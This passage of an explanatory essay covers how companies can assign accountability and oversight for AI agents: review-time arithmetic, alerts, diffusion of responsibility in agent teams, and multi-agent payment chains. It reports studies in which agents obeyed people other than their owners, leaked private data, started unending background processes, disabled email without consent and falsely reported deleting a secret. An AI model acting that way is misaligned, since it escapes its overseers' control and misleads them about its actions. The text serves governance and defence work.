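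The theory of Baum and colleagues is a philosophical argument, and they acknowledge difficulties with it. One is moral luck, since two sponsors can set identical limits and only one of them happens to receive the malicious invoice. Another is an illusion of control. A sponsor who has written careful rules may feel in charge of an agent that does not follow them, so somebody has to keep checking whether it does.

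### Eighty hours of reviews

Checking takes time. Suppose the engineer looks after sixty agents and reviews each of them every quarter for twenty minutes:

60 agents × 4 reviews × 20 minutes = 4,800 minutes, or 80 hours a year

That total of two working weeks seems manageable, but twenty minutes is only enough for the engineer to check an agent's permissions and a small sample of its work. The invoice-review agent handles about 900 invoices a month, so it makes about 2,700 proposals between reviews. If the engineer spent the whole twenty minutes on those proposals, they would have less than half a second for each.

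Monthly reviews would raise the total to 240 hours a year and still leave 900 proposals between reviews. If the engineer were accountable for 250 agents, which could happen through a careless default, even quarterly reviews would take 333 hours a year. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) reports that practitioners said organisations struggle to oversee every agent and every decision. They also feared that agents would keep giving themselves new tasks with no clear owner to stop them.

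The company can limit the number of agents per person. If the engineer has 40 hours a year for reviews, they can look after thirty agents at 80 minutes each. This limit is a calculation and isn't based on research into how many agents a person can oversee. A simple count can also mislead, because thirty nearly identical agents may need less attention than five unusual ones.

Scaling the reviews to the risk would use the time better. Suppose six of the sixty agents can change records or influence payments. The engineer reviews those six for an hour every quarter, which takes 24 hours a year, and the other 54 for twenty minutes once a year, which takes 18. The total falls from 80 hours to 42, even though the riskiest agents get three times as much review time as before. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a similar approach to individual actions, classifying them by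 impact, likelihood and reversibility. This is sensible expert advice, but it doesn't come from a trial.

Between reviews, software has to do most of the monitoring. The agencies warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, and that an agent's tools may act outside the area being monitored. People are also bad at watching a system that nearly always works. Elish cites research showing that pilots' awareness generally decreased as automation increased. The company therefore alerts the engineer when an agent crosses a limit, such as by reading a new kind of record.

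That research is good evidence against relying on constant human attention, but it does not show that alerts work. On Flight 447, the stall warning stopped when the aircraft's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading. Whenever a pilot began to correct the angle, the reading became valid and the warning started again. An alert can mislead the person it is meant to help, so the engineer should test what each one does when data is missing and keep only those that require a decision.

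Automatic expiry deals with agents that nobody reviews. The operating dates in Kushwaha's draft would set an expiry for a whole agent, as an access package's end date does for a bundle of permissions. Expiry limits how long an unwatched agent can get new access, if the systems enforce the date. It cannot prevent harm before then, and an owner in a hurry can renew sixty agents in a minute. The company asks owners to name one thing each agent has done since its last renewal, which is hard to do without checking its activity.

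### When each person assumes another is watching

Adding people does not necessarily increase attention, because people tend to do less about a problem when others could also deal with it. This diffusion of responsibility is a risk in large sponsor groups and, to a lesser degree, when the two roles are separated. For example, the head of accounts payable may assume that the engineer reads every alert, while the engineer assumes that finance would notice a bad proposal.

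Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found diffusion of responsibility among AI agents. Their tests did not include human sponsors, so the results are only an analogy for how people in a company behave.

In one experiment, either a single agent or a team of nine had to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The agents' goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient, but they could not meet both. In each team, one agent managed the project and divided the work among eight coders, and all nine used the same model.

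Teams caught fewer cases than single agents. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams. With the two least capable models, the difference was about 5 points or less. In a second experiment, on recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview instead had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

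The transcripts of the sepsis experiment suggest why. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software as a whole, to discover that it would harm patients, and to try to fix the harm if they did. Across the models, the estimated gap between single agents and teams was 24 points, and it shrank to 4 once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours. This is fairly good evidence for diffusion of responsibility, but another AI model classified the behaviours with access to each run's outcome, and the link was much weaker in the news experiment.

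The researchers then tried to close the gap. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety did not work, and having agents review each other's code was unreliable. Appointing one coder as safety lead, with the power to change any file, raised the share of sepsis cases caught by about 26 percentage points over an ordinary team, but the benefit varied between models. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the managing agent, and raised the share by about 32 points. In a third experiment, on writing consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead brought teams using an older model above the single-agent score.

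A company that runs teams of agents can apply this finding by making one agent the safety lead, with the job of testing the team's combined output. It should repeat the study on its own models, because the original covered only Anthropic's. The safety lead would still be software, so a person would have to answer for the team.

The study suggests the hypothesis that one human sponsor with a clear duty and the power to act may do better than many with a general duty to care. The invented company already records one accountable person in each sponsor group. It now also records who reads alerts first and who covers for that person, and an alert stays open until one of them accepts it. Once a quarter, the security analyst sends a harmless test alert and times the response. This gives the company evidence about its own staff, which a study of AI agents cannot provide.

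### When an agent obeys someone other than its owner

An attentive owner can still lose control if the agent follows other people's instructions. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in which twenty researchers tried to make a group of agents misbehave. The agents had email accounts, a shared chat service, lasting memory and broad control over their own computers. Each had an owner, defined as the person who set it up, controlled its environment and could change or revoke its permissions. This role includes most of what the invented company divides between the sponsor and the engineer.

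Agents that had owners did not always serve them. Some agents carried out commands for people with no authority over them, as long as the request was not obviously harmful. Others disclosed private information or turned a brief request into a background process with no end. One agent disabled its own email at the request of someone other than its owner, without the owner's knowledge or consent. It reported that it had deleted a secret, but the information was still recoverable.

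Shapira and colleagues ask who was at fault in the email case: the person who made the request, the agent, the owner who had not set access controls, the developers whose software allowed such broad access, or the company that trained the model. They leave the question open and conclude that, under current designs, responsibility in such systems can be neither clearly attributed nor enforced.

One reason they give is that an agent has no reliable record of whom it serves and what it owes others. The owner's name may appear in its instructions, but the model receives those instructions as text, along with emails and messages from everyone else, so a stranger who writes convincingly can have as much influence as the owner.

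The study was a deliberate attempt to find weaknesses in agents that had unusually few restrictions. It shows that these failures can happen, but it does not measure how often they would happen in a well-run company. The agents also resisted some of the attempts to make them fail. Even so, the study is good evidence that naming an owner in an agent's instructions does not give that person control.

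Control has to come from permissions that the agent cannot change. At the invented company, only the engineer can edit the invoice-review agent's instructions, and the agent cannot delete records, no matter who asks. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also want a human to approve actions that are hard to reverse, and want the organisation's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when approval is needed.

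Such rules would also help answer the question of who is at fault. In a similar case at the company, the engineer would explain why the agent could disable its email, and the sponsor would explain why it needed an email account. The person who made the request would answer for the request. Each would explain only what they could have prevented. They would need the system's logs, because the agent's report of what it did might be false.

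### When several agents approve one payment

The joint guidance from the six agencies describes a harder case, in which several agents work together to approve a payment and the result is wrong. One agent plans the task, another retrieves information and a third carries out the action, each with a limited view. The logs are fragmented, so it is hard to establish which agent or design decision caused the error.

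Suppose the invented company had expanded its invoice-review agent into a team of agents. A coordinating agent receives an invoice and asks a second agent for the supplier's details. The second agent returns a bank account that the supplier has closed. A third recognizes the supplier and gives the payment a low risk score, and a fourth pays because the score is low. The money goes to the wrong place even though every agent did roughly what its owner had set it up to do.

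The company could assign accountability for each agent, each workflow (the whole process from invoice to payment), or each orchestrating agent (one that gives tasks to others).

| Accountability for each | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Someone looks after every agent's settings and credentials | Nobody answers for errors that arise between agents |
| Workflow | One person answers for whether the right supplier gets paid | An agent that serves several workflows may have no single person looking after it |
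| Orchestrating agent | New helpers have an accountable person as soon as they start | It is unclear who answers when agents call each other directly or a helper belongs to another department |

These options can work together. The head of accounts payable should sponsor the whole payment workflow, because finance cares about the payment, not which agent made it. Each permanent agent should have its own oversight owner, because someone has to maintain it even if three departments use it. The people accountable for an agent can also be accountable for any temporary helpers it starts. This division is based on what each person can control, but none of the studies above compares it with the alternatives.

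Adding agents may not make a payment safer if they all rely on the same source. The agencies suggest requiring several agents to agree before an action of moderate risk, and adding human approval when the stakes are high. But Shapira and colleagues describe two agents that correctly agreed a message was fraudulent after both had relied on the account that the message said an attacker had taken over. Their agreement added confidence but no independent check. In the payment team, a useful second check would compare the bank account with a separate source instead of asking another agent to read the same record.

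Helpers also bring back the problem of workload, because nobody can review each one if the coordinating agent starts two hundred a day. The engineer can instead answer for the rules that set how many helpers may run at once, what they may read and when they must stop. The agencies advise organisations to forbid unapproved delegation unless it has an expiry timer and a recorded chain of grants. Each record in that chain should show who or what passed on the authority, to which agent, for what task and until when. As with agents that own other agents, the chain should lead back to a person.

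The company can test this before anything goes wrong. Once a quarter, the security analyst picks a completed payment and tries to name every agent that contributed to it and the person who answers for each. If the analyst reaches a helper that no longer exists and left no record, the engineer stops the coordinating agent from starting new helpers until its logging works.
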